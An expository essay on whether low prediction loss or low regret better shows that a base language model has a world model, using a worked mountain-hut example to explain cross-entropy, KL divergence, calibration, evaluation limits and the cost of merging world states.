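# Does low prediction loss or low regret better show that a base model has a world model?

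## What "world model" can mean, and the two arguments that a system has one

In artificial intelligence, a world model is whatever a system contains that lets it predict how some part of the world will go. The phrase spread through machine learning after David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a paper called *World Models* in 2018, about agents that learn to forecast future states from past states and actions. Researchers have since carried it over to language models, whose basic task is to continue a text, and there it has no settled meaning. In April 2025 a panel at the first World Models Workshop, part of the machine-learning conference ICLR, took up the question of what its members meant by the term. Ha and Schmidhuber both sat on it. The answers differed substantially, according to an attendee's blog post, *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?*

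People argue that a trained system has a world model on two main grounds. Either it predicts text well, or it achieves goals well over many steps in an environment that its actions affect. The two arguments start from different kinds of system and different measures of success, and they reach different conclusions, though both use the term "world model".

### What goes in and what comes out

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a corpus. It has not yet had the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that would turn it into an assistant. Its input is a sequence of tokens, and its output is a probability for each token in the vocabulary. To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), an essay on causal structure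 in text, calls the idea of next-token prediction astonishingly simple and says that performance at it depends in an almost law-like way on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computation used in training. The input need not contain a goal, and the output is an action only in the thin sense that writing a token is one.

An agent with goals has different inputs and outputs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies goal-conditioned policies, which take a history (the states so far and the agent's actions in them) and a stated goal, and return an action. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot is told either to repair a faulty machine or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The repair is a sequence of sub-goals, each with its own action and desired outcome. The number of sub-goals in such a sequence is the depth of the goal,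 n.

The paper treats the robot's surroundings as a controlled Markov process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, but no reward. Those probabilities make up the transition function.

### Loss, calibration and regret

Suppose a mountain hut is cold every evening. Each evening the caretaker tosses two coins and lights the stove unless both land heads, so the stove burns on three nights in four. The hut is warm the next morning with probability 0.8 if the stove was lit and 0.4 if it wasn't. Each morning a guest writes "warm" or "cold" in the hut's diary. In the long run, 70% of the entries are "warm" (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7).

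Cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A model that always gives "warm" a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36 nats on a warm morning and 1.20 on a cold one, which averages 0.61. This is the entropy floor, the lowest average loss possible for a predictor that sees only earlier diary entries, because nothing in those entries reveals how the coins or the weather will turn out. A model that gives "warm" 0.9 averages 0.76, and the difference of 0.15 is its excess loss. Excess loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true to the predicted next-token distribution, which is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

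A model is calibrated if events it gives probability q happen in a fraction q of cases. The 0.7 model is calibrated. If the guests also note, before the word for the temperature, whether there is fresh ash in the stove, a model that gives "warm" 0.8 after ash and 0.4 after no ash is calibrated. So is a model that ignores the ash and still gives 0.7, since seven in ten mornings are warm. The model that uses the ash has a lower loss on the temperature word (0.54 nats against 0.61), but both are calibrated, so a model can be calibrated and still have learned almost none of what it could have.

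An agent's regret on a goal is one minus the ratio of its probability of achieving the goal to the best achievable probability. For example, an agent that controls the stove might have the goal of two warm mornings in a row, which is a goal of depth two. Lighting the stove both evenings succeeds with probability 0.64, the best achievable. An agent that lights it only on the first evening succeeds with probability 0.32, so its regret is 0.5. An agent can have zero regret and still fail often. The best achievable probability of ten warm mornings in a row is about 0.11, so an agent that reaches it fails about nine times in ten. Richens and colleagues call their version of regret the failure rate, δ, and require it to hold for every goal up to depth n, not on average.

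Excess loss and regret both compare a system's performance with the best possible performance, so anyone reporting either has to know what that best is. One line of arithmetic gives it in the hut example, but there is no such calculation for the text of the internet.

### The argument from prediction

This argument began informally. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, some commentators reasoned that spelling, grammar and staying on topic account for most of the possible improvement in predicting text, so a model learns them early. Once it has nearly mastered them, it can improve further only through logical consistency and through predicting how people and things behave. They concluded that, at some point, a better language model must be a better model of the world. Nobody could tell how close that point was to the entropy floor.

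Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known version of the argument in March 2023, in a conversation with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang the day after GPT-4 launched. He said that when we train a large network to predict the next word of many different internet texts, "we are learning a world model". In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes text as a projection of the world. He says that a network that compresses text very well learns some representation of the process that produced it, and that this representation becomes more faithful as the network predicts more accurately. NVIDIA's report of the event, *AI Opener* (2023), shortens the remark so that the network seems to learn the projection itself, rather than learn about the world from it. The transcript's version is the better one to examine because a projection can lose information,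 as even a perfectly sharp shadow leaves out an object's colour.

Sutskever traced the idea to OpenAI's early years, when he believed that compressing data well would force a network to extract the data's hidden structure. His evidence was the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a small network that Alec Radford and others at OpenAI had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. They found that the unit's activity tracked whether a review was favourable.

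He also offered Huang the illustration of predicting the next word in a detective novel when the detective is about to name the culprit. It is hard to deny that doing this reliably requires following the plot. Suppose, though, that the novel runs to 100,000 tokens and eight suspects remain. A model that gives each suspect equal probability has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1 nats, on the name (counting it as one token), which is about 0.00002 nats per token when averaged over the book. The illustration therefore supports a claim about perfect prediction, but it also shows that a model can fail to follow the plot with almost no increase in its average loss.

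In another interview that spring, *ilya sutskever*, Patel suggested to Sutskever that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Sutskever answered that "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind the token, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who write. This is a stronger claim than that the model represents some process, and he gave no separate argument for the stronger claim.

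Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The model's excess loss on text from some source is close to zero.
2. Excess loss is the average divergence of the model's next-token probabilities from the true ones. So the model's probabilities are, on average over text from that source, close to the true ones.
3. The true probabilities depend on the state of the world that the text describes.
4. A system can get such probabilities right across many different texts only by drawing the distinctions between world states on which they depend.
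5. Therefore the model contains a model of the world behind the text.

Premise 1 can be checked by measurement and premise 2 is mathematics, so most of the dispute is over premises 3 and 4. Against premise 3, *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models mimic the human world model rather than the world itself, because what people write reflects a heavily compressed picture of their surroundings. This objection doesn't change the form of the argument, but it changes what "the world" refers to in the conclusion. A model of what people believe will repeat the errors they share. Premise 4 is an empirical claim about how systems come to predict well, and whether it is true depends on what counts as "drawing a distinction".

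### The argument from regret

The second argument is recent and comes with a theorem. Stated in the same form:

1. The environment is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions. Its probabilities do not change over time, some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, and the agent sees the state in full.
2. The agent's regret is at most δ for every goal up to some depth n greater than one.
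3. The choices of any such agent determine estimates of the transition probabilities, with a bounded error that shrinks as δ falls or n grows (this is the theorem).
4. Therefore the agent's policy contains an approximate transition function, and in that sense a world model.

Richens and colleagues stress that this holds whatever the agent's architecture and training. They also note that the theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not whether the agent uses it to plan.

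Readers have conflated the two arguments, which resemble each other mostly in a shared phrase. The theorem does not prove what Sutskever claimed in 2023, although *No World Model, No General AI* (Suwandi, 2025) presents it as proof. Sutskever was talking about a system that predicts text, and none of the theorem's premises involve text, tokens or loss. A base model with zero excess loss does not thereby satisfy premise 2 of the regret argument, because as it stands it has no goal and no record of successfully pursuing one.

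### Four senses of the phrase

Four meanings are in use, and each lets its owner answer a harder question about the hut.

| Sense | What the system has | A question about the hut that it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A conditional distribution over observations | How likely is "warm" as tomorrow's entry? |
| 2 | Internal distinctions that match world states | Was the stove alight last night? |
| 3 | A transition function, giving the effect of each action | How likely is a warm morning if one lights the stove, and if one does not? |
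| 4 | A causal model that also answers counterfactuals | The stove was lit and the morning was warm. Would it have been warm anyway? |

**Sense 1** applies to every language model because of its architecture. The last step of a language model turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and those numbers are a distribution over the next token given the previous ones. Even a network with random weights has such a distribution. So does a coin, which would score 0.69 nats in the hut. Saying that a base model has a world model in this sense therefore means only that it is a next-token predictor. The only open question is how accurate the distribution is, which excess loss measures.

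Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, takes the free version to its extreme. He defines a world model as a set of states, actions, a transition function and a starting distribution. Every autoregressive language model fits this definition if the state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Dubois calls this a degenerate case and concedes that the transition is trivial. It looks like a transition function, sense 3, and it makes no errors, but it describes only how tokens are added to a text. A definition of this kind therefore requires very little until it specifies what the states represent. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the field, that many tasks satisfy the usual formulas without serving the purpose of a world model.

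Even a perfect distribution over observations does not determine the hut's transition function. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes predictors that take the current action as an input from those that do not, and points out that the latter implicitly average over the behaviour in their data. The diary model's 0.7 is such an average, of 0.8 with the stove and 0.4 without. The average would also be 0.7 if the two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.6 and 1.0, in which case the stove would make the hut colder. The plain diary of "warm" and "cold" entries and the model's loss are the same in all three huts.

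**Sense 2** is what most people who study the insides of language models have in mind. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the most careful definition. The world W gives rise to data, the data pass through the first part of the network, and this yields an internal state Z. The network contains a world model M if some simple function, for instance a linear one, reads off from Z what an equally understandable function would read off from the world directly. In the hut, M might be the single fact "stove lit". Three further conditions keep the definition from being empty:

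- The model is *learned* if no comparably simple function could read the same fact off the raw input. Otherwise the data held the map already and the network deserves no credit.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function can read the fact off the output, since a network trained to report on stoves will naturally represent stoves.
- It is *causal* if the fact, as the network represents it, helps determine some aspect of the output.

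Their worked example is the sentiment neuron. The network generated negative reviews when the OpenAI researchers fixed that unit at one value, and positive reviews when they fixed it at another.

Li and colleagues deny that perfect accuracy is enough for a system to have a world model. A program could predict every next tic-tac-toe board from a lookup table of move sequences, and they find it unhelpful to call that a model of the game. This is a direct objection to premise 4 of the prediction argument. A defender can reply that no table could cover the sentences of a language, so a predictor of text has to find a more compact method. That is plausible, but it adds a premise about the size of the task, and it does not establish that the more compact method involves representing the states of the world.

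*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025), the paper that the ICLR attendee's post explains, gives a second definition in this family. In this definition, hidden variables produce observations through an invertible process, and a network has learned a world model if its representation recovers those variables up to a simple transformation. The post's objection to loss is the same as the earlier one to accuracy, since two models can have the same minimal training loss even if one has found the regularities and the other has memorised patterns. Invertibility is a severe requirement for text, because nobody can recover from the entry "warm" alone whether the stove was lit.

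*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a result on the other side. It considers codes that stand for world states and scores each code by the next-token loss it permits. Giving two states the same code adds no loss exactly when they lead to the same next-token probabilities in every context that occurs. If every pair of states differs in these probabilities in at least one such context, a code with zero excess loss must keep all the states apart. In the hut, merging "lit" with "unlit" raises the loss by 0.07 nats per entry, from 0.54 to 0.61. This is a provable form of premise 4. However, the code has access to the world state itself, while a base model has only text, and the code can ignore any difference that never affects the text without adding loss.

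**Sense 3** is the older usage, from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by acting. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines the term by how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on an agent's actions. Richens and colleagues adopt this sense, counting any approximation of the transition function with bounded error as a world model. They explicitly distinguish it from a representation of the environment's state alone, which is sense 2. Li and colleagues make the same distinction but use sense 2, leaving the effects of actions to later work. *From Word to World* (2025) applies sense 3 to language models, treating world modelling as predicting the next state of a text-based environment while an agent interacts with it. Its favourable results are for models with additional training on the dynamics of those environments, so they do not carry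 over to a base model without that training.

Each successive sense of the four lets a system answer more questions, but a system can have a world model in a later sense without having one in the earlier senses. The regret argument shows how to recover a transition function from an agent's choices without looking inside the agent. A gigantic table that listed the right action for every history and goal would therefore count as having a world model, though it would fail the definition of Li and colleagues for the same reason as the tic-tac-toe program. Someone who holds that a world model must be a structure inside the system will find the regret argument's conclusion too weak, while someone who wants to know what would happen if the stove were lit may not care where the answer is stored.

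**Sense 4** requires more than a transition function can determine. Suppose the stove was lit last night and the morning was warm. The figures 0.8 and 0.4 are not enough to work out the probability that it would have been warm without the stove. If the stove never does harm, every night that would have been warm without it is also warm with it, and the probability is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. But the stove may sometimes smoke, so that guests open the windows and lose warmth they would otherwise have had. If this happens on one night in five, the most that the two figures allow, the probability is 0.25. The transition function is the same in both cases, and an agent with zero regret would behave identically in either.

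Richens and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. When a state consists of two variables that change together, the transition probabilities are nearly always compatible with either variable causing the other, and an agent can plan well without knowing which is the cause. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) does establish that an agent has a causal model, but it requires the agent to adapt to changes in the environment as well as achieve new goals in a familiar one.

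## How to turn a measured loss into a claim about probabilities

The prediction argument infers from a low excess loss that the model's probabilities are close to the true ones. The mathematics is short. Most of the difficulty is in measuring the excess loss, because a measured loss is an average over a sample and nobody knows the entropy floor of text.

### From loss to divergence

Take a single context, and let p be the true distribution over the next token and q the model's distribution. If the token x occurs, the model's loss is −ln q(x), which equals −ln p(x) + ln [p(x)/q(x)]. Tokens occur with probability p, so the first term averages out to the entropy of p and the second to the KL divergence from p to q. Averaging again over contexts gives

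loss = entropy floor + average KL divergence.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states this as an exact identity. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so a model can reach the floor only by giving every token its true probability in every context that occurs. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the logarithmic loss is essentially the only strictly proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the event that occurred, which is why the loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

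The divergences add up in the same way, because the probability of a sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities (the chain rule), and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The divergence between the true and the model's distribution over 100-token continuations is therefore the sum of 100 average next-token divergences, with the contexts drawn from real text. An excess of 0.01 nats per token becomes 1 nat over 100 tokens. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024) prove in *Next-token prediction capacity* that the next-token distributions uniquely determine the distribution over whole sequences, so the sum leaves out nothing about the source's text.

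### From divergence to error in probability

A divergence of 1 nat is hard to interpret, so the next step is to convert it to total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It also equals half the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes, as *GLOBE* (2026) sets out for a language model's vocabulary. If the true probability of "warm" is 0.7 and the model gives 0.9, the total variation is at least 0.2. For longer continuations, an event can be any set of continuations, such as all those in which a guest complains of the cold, in any wording.

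By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation between the true and predicted distributions is at most the square root of half their KL divergence. *Combinatorial Characterizations of the Learnability of Conditional Distributions* (2026) applies this inequality to cross-entropy to turn a loss into a claim about probabilities. The 0.9 forecast has a divergence of 0.15 nats, so its total variation is at most 0.28, and the actual value is 0.2. The same bound holds for averages over contexts, because the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average.

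For an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, the limits are:

| Length of continuation (tokens) | Total divergence (nats) | Limit on average total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.00 |

This bound is strong for one token. At 100 tokens, it still allows the model to give a probability of 0.9 to an event whose true probability is 0.2. At 200 tokens, it rules nothing out, because the total variation distance between two distributions is never more than 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a bound of 0.93 at that length, which is barely more useful.

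The real error may be much smaller than these upper limits, but it need not be. Suppose that a text records the tosses of a fair coin and that a model always assigns heads a probability of 0.57. Its excess loss is about 0.01 nats per toss and its error on each toss is 0.07, so the one-token limit is tight. The true probability of 54 or more heads in 100 tosses is about 0.24, but the model assigns it about 0.76, so a bias too small to matter on one toss produces an error of 0.52 over 100 tosses.

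The limits also apply to text that the model writes itself. During training, a model always continues real text, even after a bad prediction. This is called teacher forcing. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out that small errors can compound once the model continues its own output. The growth with length shown in the table is the most that these errors can compound.

The same square root appears in guarantees about decisions. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan et al., 2026) studies coding agents that forecast the result of an action before taking it. Suppose an agent picks the candidate action with the best forecast, and each forecast's error is measured by its divergence from the true distribution of outcomes. The paper proves that the agent's expected score in that step falls short of the best candidate's by at most the maximum score times the square root of twice the largest divergence.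 If that divergence is 0.01 nats, the shortfall is at most about 14% of the maximum score. The forecasts must be accurate for every candidate, including those the agent rejects, and a low average loss on a corpus doesn't guarantee that.

### Calibration without information

Suppose a flag flies over a mountain pass on half of all mornings. Snow follows on 90% of the mornings when the flag flies and 10% of the mornings when it doesn't. A forecaster who ignores the flag and always gives snow a 50% chance is calibrated, like the model that ignored the ash in the stove. Yet every forecast is off by 0.4 from the true probability given the flag, and the forecaster's loss is 0.693 nats, while the lowest average loss possible for someone who can see the flag is 0.325.

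If we group the contexts in which a model gives the same forecast, we can write its excess loss as the sum of two parts, miscalibration and lost information. Miscalibration is the divergence between how often the event happens in each group and the forecast for that group. Lost information measures how much the true probabilities vary within each group. The 50% forecaster has no miscalibration, so its entire excess loss of 0.368 nats is lost information.

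A second forecaster looks at the flag but is overconfident, giving snow 99% when it flies and 1% when it doesn't. Events given 99% happen only 90% of the time, so this forecaster is badly calibrated. But the excess loss is 0.145 nats, less than half that of the calibrated forecaster, and each forecast is off by only 0.09. A low excess loss implies that a model is close to calibrated, but a calibrated model can still have a high excess loss.

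Training a model towards low loss should also push it towards calibration, because correcting a miscalibrated model's probabilities reduces its loss. Suppose the model gives a total probability of 0.6 to a set of texts that makes up half the corpus. Scaling down the probabilities of those texts, and scaling up the rest to compensate, would reduce the loss. If no such adjustment can improve a model, it must already give the set its true share. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) uses this reasoning to argue that base models should be nearly calibrated in a weak sense, which concerns the total probability of the texts that a model rates above some threshold.

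They then argue that calibrated base models will produce falsehoods. If the training text gives no way to tell the true title of an obscure dissertation from other plausible titles, a calibrated model spreads its probability over many titles, and most of those it generates will be wrong. When they asked three popular chat systems for the title of Adam Kalai's own dissertation, each gave a different wrong answer.

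### Where the errors can hide

The limit of 0.07 is an average over contexts, weighted by how often they occur in the training distribution. A model with an overall excess of 0.01 nats could have a divergence of 10 nats on one context in a thousand and predict perfectly everywhere else. A model has a divergence of 10 nats if it gives a probability of 0.000045 to a token that is certain to come next. A corpus of a trillion tokens could contain a billion such contexts.

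The excess on any part of the data can be as large as the overall excess divided by that part's share. If diaries from mountain huts make up one token in 100,000, an overall excess of 0.01 nats per token allows an excess of 1,000 nats per token on the diaries, which is too loose a bound to be useful. A claim about the diaries therefore requires measuring the loss on them separately.

Errors are likely to be uneven across contexts. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) considers a context with k possible next tokens and a learner that estimates their probabilities from observed frequencies. The number of observations the learner needs to reach a given total variation error is proportional to k and inversely proportional to the square of the error. For an error of 0.07, ignoring constants, that is about 400 observations with two possible tokens and about 20,000 with a hundred.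 These figures are not predictions for language models, which, unlike a table of frequencies, share information between contexts. But they suggest that a model's probabilities will become accurate last in open-ended contexts.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports a related pattern from comparing models of different sizes with an "oracle", a reference model standing in for the truth. Larger models agreed with the oracle more often on average, but diverged further from it when they disagreed. As models grew, the share of squared error due to variance rather than bias rose from 31% to 49%. This is only indirect evidence about excess loss, because it measures distance from another model rather than from the true distribution, but it does count against assuming that every error shrinks in proportion when the average falls.

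A model can also have a low loss on a particular text and still predict it wrongly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a broad class of transformers. If such a model predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it predicts wrongly but with very low perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. As with the detective novel, a single wrong token in a long text can have almost no effect on the average.

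### What a held-out sample can establish

The loss in the identity is an expectation over the source, and training loss is a poor substitute for it. Madden and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer can reach the entropy floor of the training corpus if it has roughly as many parameters as the number of distinct contexts times the vocabulary size. Most long contexts occur only once in a corpus, so this floor is close to zero, and a model can approach it by memorising which token came next. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran, 2026) found a milder form of the problem on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Longer contexts lowered both training and test loss, but typically lowered training loss more.

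Researchers therefore measure loss on held-out text, which the model was not trained on. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) proves that even this can fail. The paper calls a measure of quality evaluable if some score, computed from a large enough sample of test documents, ranks any two models correctly, up to a constant factor and a small additive error. The documents are drawn independently from the true distribution, and the same sample size must suffice whatever that distribution is. Neither KL divergence nor cross-entropy, which differs from it by a constant, is evaluable in this sense.

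The cause is rare documents with enormous losses. Suppose the model gives almost no probability to a kind of document that makes up one in ten million. A test set of a million documents has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. In that case, the measured loss is the same whether the model's loss on such a document is a thousand nats or a trillion, although a trillion would add 100,000 nats to the true average.

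This proof lets a model's probabilities be arbitrarily small, but real models have a lower limit. Kavian and colleagues' theorem assumes that the scores from which a model computes its probabilities lie between −B and B. The loss on one token is then at most 2B plus the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 51 nats if B is 20 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. With that bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, requires about 48 million independent documents to guarantee with 95% confidence that the measured average per-token loss is within 0.01 nats of the true value.

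In practice, evaluators calculate error bars from the spread of losses in the sample, and these are far narrower. They are reasonable as long as the sample contains the kinds of document that matter, but Aiyer and colleagues' rare documents violate that assumption. The problem also arises in applied work such as *CELEUS* (2026), which offers a method for certifying evaluations of language models. Its guarantee requires an upper limit on the loss. For cross-entropy, the experiment used the largest loss observed in the pool of test items as that limit, so the paper presents those results as an empirical comparison, without claiming to have verified the guarantee.

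Bounded tests avoid this difficulty. If a test returns 1 when a document has some property and 0 when it doesn't, an evaluator can compare how often real documents and the model's documents pass. Estimating one of these frequencies to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,000 documents and requires no assumption about rare events. Aiyer and colleagues prove that the worst discrepancy over a whole class of tests can also be estimated if the class is not too rich. Total variation corresponds to the class of all possible tests, which is too rich. A suitable score can still rank models by total variation to within a factor of three, but perplexity can do so only under additional conditions. An evaluator who cares about specific properties of text will often learn more by testing for them than by measuring loss more precisely.

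### The unknown entropy floor

Even an exact loss would not give the excess while the floor is unknown. Researchers get round this in several ways.

Researchers can build an artificial language whose floor, the lowest achievable loss, is known. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on such languages, each with a corpus of about 100 million tokens. The floor was about 0.596 nats per token, and random guessing would have had a loss of 1.79. Every model's lowest loss was within 1% of the floor, an excess of less than 0.006 nats, which limits the average next-token error to about 0.055. So transformers can get very close to the true probabilities of a source, but each of these sources was a small set of rules with a tiny vocabulary.

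A common way to estimate the floor for natural text is to fit a curve to loss against model size and take the level where the curve flattens out. The estimate depends on which curve is fitted. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* cites recent evidence that the usual law breaks down at very large scales, where loss falls more slowly than the law predicts. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) refits part of its excess-loss curve for each candidate value of the floor and finds that the trend it reports depends on the value chosen.

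A third method uses a strong model's loss as an estimate of the floor. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) does this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and RecurrentGemma-9B, and concludes that RecurrentGemma-9B gives a poor approximation at very short context lengths, where its loss is much higher than the others'. A model's true loss can't be below the floor, so this method always overestimates the floor and underestimates how far other models' losses exceed it.

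At the scale of the worked example, the choice of floor greatly affects the limit on a model's error. Suppose a base model's held-out loss is 1.90 nats. Its average next-token error is at most 0.07 if the floor is 1.89, 0.22 if the floor is 1.80, and 0.32 if the floor is 1.70. A researcher who knows the floor only to within 0.1 nats can't claim the 0.07 limit.

The difference between two models' losses can be interpreted without knowing the floor, because the floor cancels. If one model has a loss of 1.90 nats and another has 1.80 on the same contexts, the first is at least 0.10 above the floor. The same reasoning applies to models trained on one corpus in different token orders. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove that the probability of a whole sequence, and so its perplexity, should not depend on the order in which a model takes the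 tokens. They then trained GPT-2 models on scientific text in forward, backward and shuffled order, and found that the results differed systematically. When two orders give different losses, the model with the higher loss must be above the floor by at least the difference. Such comparisons can show that a model is far from the floor, but not that it is near, since both models may have missed the same thing.

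### How well calibrated base models are

Calibration, unlike excess loss, can be measured without knowing the true distribution, because it compares forecasts only with what happened. The best-known result is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). OpenAI tested the model on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, before and after post-training (instruction tuning and reinforcement learning). They grouped answers by the probability the model had given them and compared each group's average probability with the share that were correct. The average gap was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training.

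This result covers only four answer letters on one exam, though it is often cited as evidence that base models' confidence matches how often they are right. A model that gave each letter 25% would also have a gap close to zero, so the gap is informative only alongside the model's accuracy. The result also does not show that next-token probabilities are calibrated in general. *CONTESTS* (2024) notes that studies of language modelling had mostly tested the calibration of top predictions or of aggregate measures, and that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had tested the full distribution.

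Language models can be poorly calibrated on questions whose outcome is uncertain. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) turned US Census records into multiple-choice questions about individuals. A person's recorded characteristics don't settle the answer, so the best possible forecast is often well short of certainty. The models' probabilities were strongly predictive but widely miscalibrated. Base models consistently overestimated the uncertainty, and instruction-tuned models underestimated it. Asking the instruction-tuned models to state a probability in words gave substantially better calibration than reading it from their answer tokens.

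The two results are compatible. An exam question has a fixed answer, so all the uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. In the census task, much of the uncertainty is in the outcome itself. According to the census study, benchmarks with settled answers can't show how well models handle this second kind of uncertainty. The hut's diary also involves it, as does much of what a world model would have to predict.

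Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, test calibration over longer stretches of text by comparing the entropy of what a model generates with its loss on human text. The two would be equal if the model's distribution were the true one, so a mismatch is evidence of excess loss that doesn't require an estimate of the floor. Earlier work had found that they diverge because the entropy per token rises as the generated text gets longer. Across models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, Cao and colleagues found that larger models accumulated this error at about the same rate as smaller ones. A match would prove little, because a model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability passes the test perfectly.

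All these figures also depend on what counts as an outcome. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, observes that models give probabilities over words, while people who make decisions need probabilities over states, such as diagnoses. He proposes fixing in advance a map from verbal responses to the states they stand for, and then testing it. A guest in the hut might write "warm", "mild" or "no need for a second blanket", and a model's probability for a warm morning is the sum of its probabilities for all such entries. The total variation limit covers these sums because it holds for any set of continuations. But it weakens as the continuations get longer, so it constrains a one-word answer far more tightly than a paragraph-long one.

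## How to test whether accurate predictions track the state of the world

A low excess loss limits how far a model's probabilities can be from the true ones on average. It doesn't by itself show that the model distinguishes the states of the world behind the text, which is what "world model" means in sense 2. One way to test for this is to calculate how many nats confusing two world states would add to a predictor's loss. If that number is larger than the model's excess loss, the model can't be confusing them.

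### What it costs to confuse two states

The 0.07 nats that it cost to merge "lit" with "unlit" in the hut are an instance of a theorem that Giulio Valentino Dalla Riva proves in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*. Each world state in a finite set has a prior probability and fixes the next-token probabilities in every context. A predictor sees the context and the state's code, which other states may share, but not the state itself. The best it can do is to average the next-token distributions of the states that share the code, weighting each by its prior probability. Its lowest attainable loss is then

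loss = entropy floor given the state + average Jensen–Shannon divergence within codes.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence of a group of distributions is the average KL divergence from each of them to their weighted mean. The theorem averages this divergence over contexts, weighted by how often they occur, and over codes, weighted by the total prior probability of the states that share each code. The divergence is zero only when all the distributions in the group are the same, so merging states increases the loss unless they give the same distribution in every training context.

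The forecaster who ignored the flag over the mountain pass merged two equally likely states. The chance of snow was 90% in one and 10% in the other. The divergence from each to their mean, 50%, is 0.368 nats, which was the forecaster's entire excess loss. But in a long text, few tokens depend on any one fact. If the two states differ in only 1% of contexts, merging them adds 0.0037 nats per token to the loss. If many other states are possible and these two have a combined prior probability of 0.1, the increase is only 0.00037 nats per token.

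Missing a distinction that rarely matters for predicting text therefore adds little to a model's loss. A model with an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token could have completely missed two of the 0.0037-nat distinctions, or more than twenty of those that add less loss.

The same arithmetic can show that a model has kept a distinction. If a model's excess loss is 0.01 nats, it can't be merging the two flag states if they differ in more than about 2.7% of contexts, because merging them would add more than 0.01 nats. It could still blur them, since giving odds of 75/25 and 25/75 adds only 0.07 nats each time, about a fifth of what ignoring the flag adds. A high loss doesn't show that a model has merged anything, because the model may keep the states apart but make poor use of the difference. Dalla Riva treats this as a separate term, the decoding gap.

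The theorem's codes depend on the world state, which a language model is never given, so the theorem's loss floor applies to a predictor that is given the state. In the hut example, the floor is 0.54 nats for someone who knows whether the stove was lit and 0.61 nats for someone who has only the earlier entries. A model that reads the plain diary and always gives "warm" a probability of 0.7 has no excess loss over the 0.61 floor, but its predictions don't distinguish nights with the stove lit from nights without. The two floors are equal only when the context reveals everything about the state that matters for the next token.

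Dalla Riva connects the theorem to transformers by choosing a passage of text as evidence for each state and adding it to the context. Two states count as merged if the model's predictions are the same whichever state's passage it reads. If the passage reports that the stove was lit, this tests whether the model responds to the report, not whether it would infer from a warm morning that the stove had been lit.

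A preference for simplicity could remove weak distinctions even when the text tests them. Dalla Riva models this preference as a penalty of β times the entropy of the codes. Separating two equally likely states adds 0.69 nats of entropy, so a distinction that lowers prediction loss by 0.0037 nats survives only if β is below about 0.0053. He doesn't claim that ordinary training minimises this penalised loss. If it did, the calculation suggests that the first distinctions to disappear would be those that improve prediction least per nat of entropy they add.

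### What small transformers learned

Dalla Riva checked the theory on transformers small enough to examine exhaustively. In most of these experiments, the world states are languages, and the texts are translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. He calculated both sides of the identity directly from the texts and found that they agree, as they must, because the identity is a theorem. The results from trained models are more informative because they weren't guaranteed.

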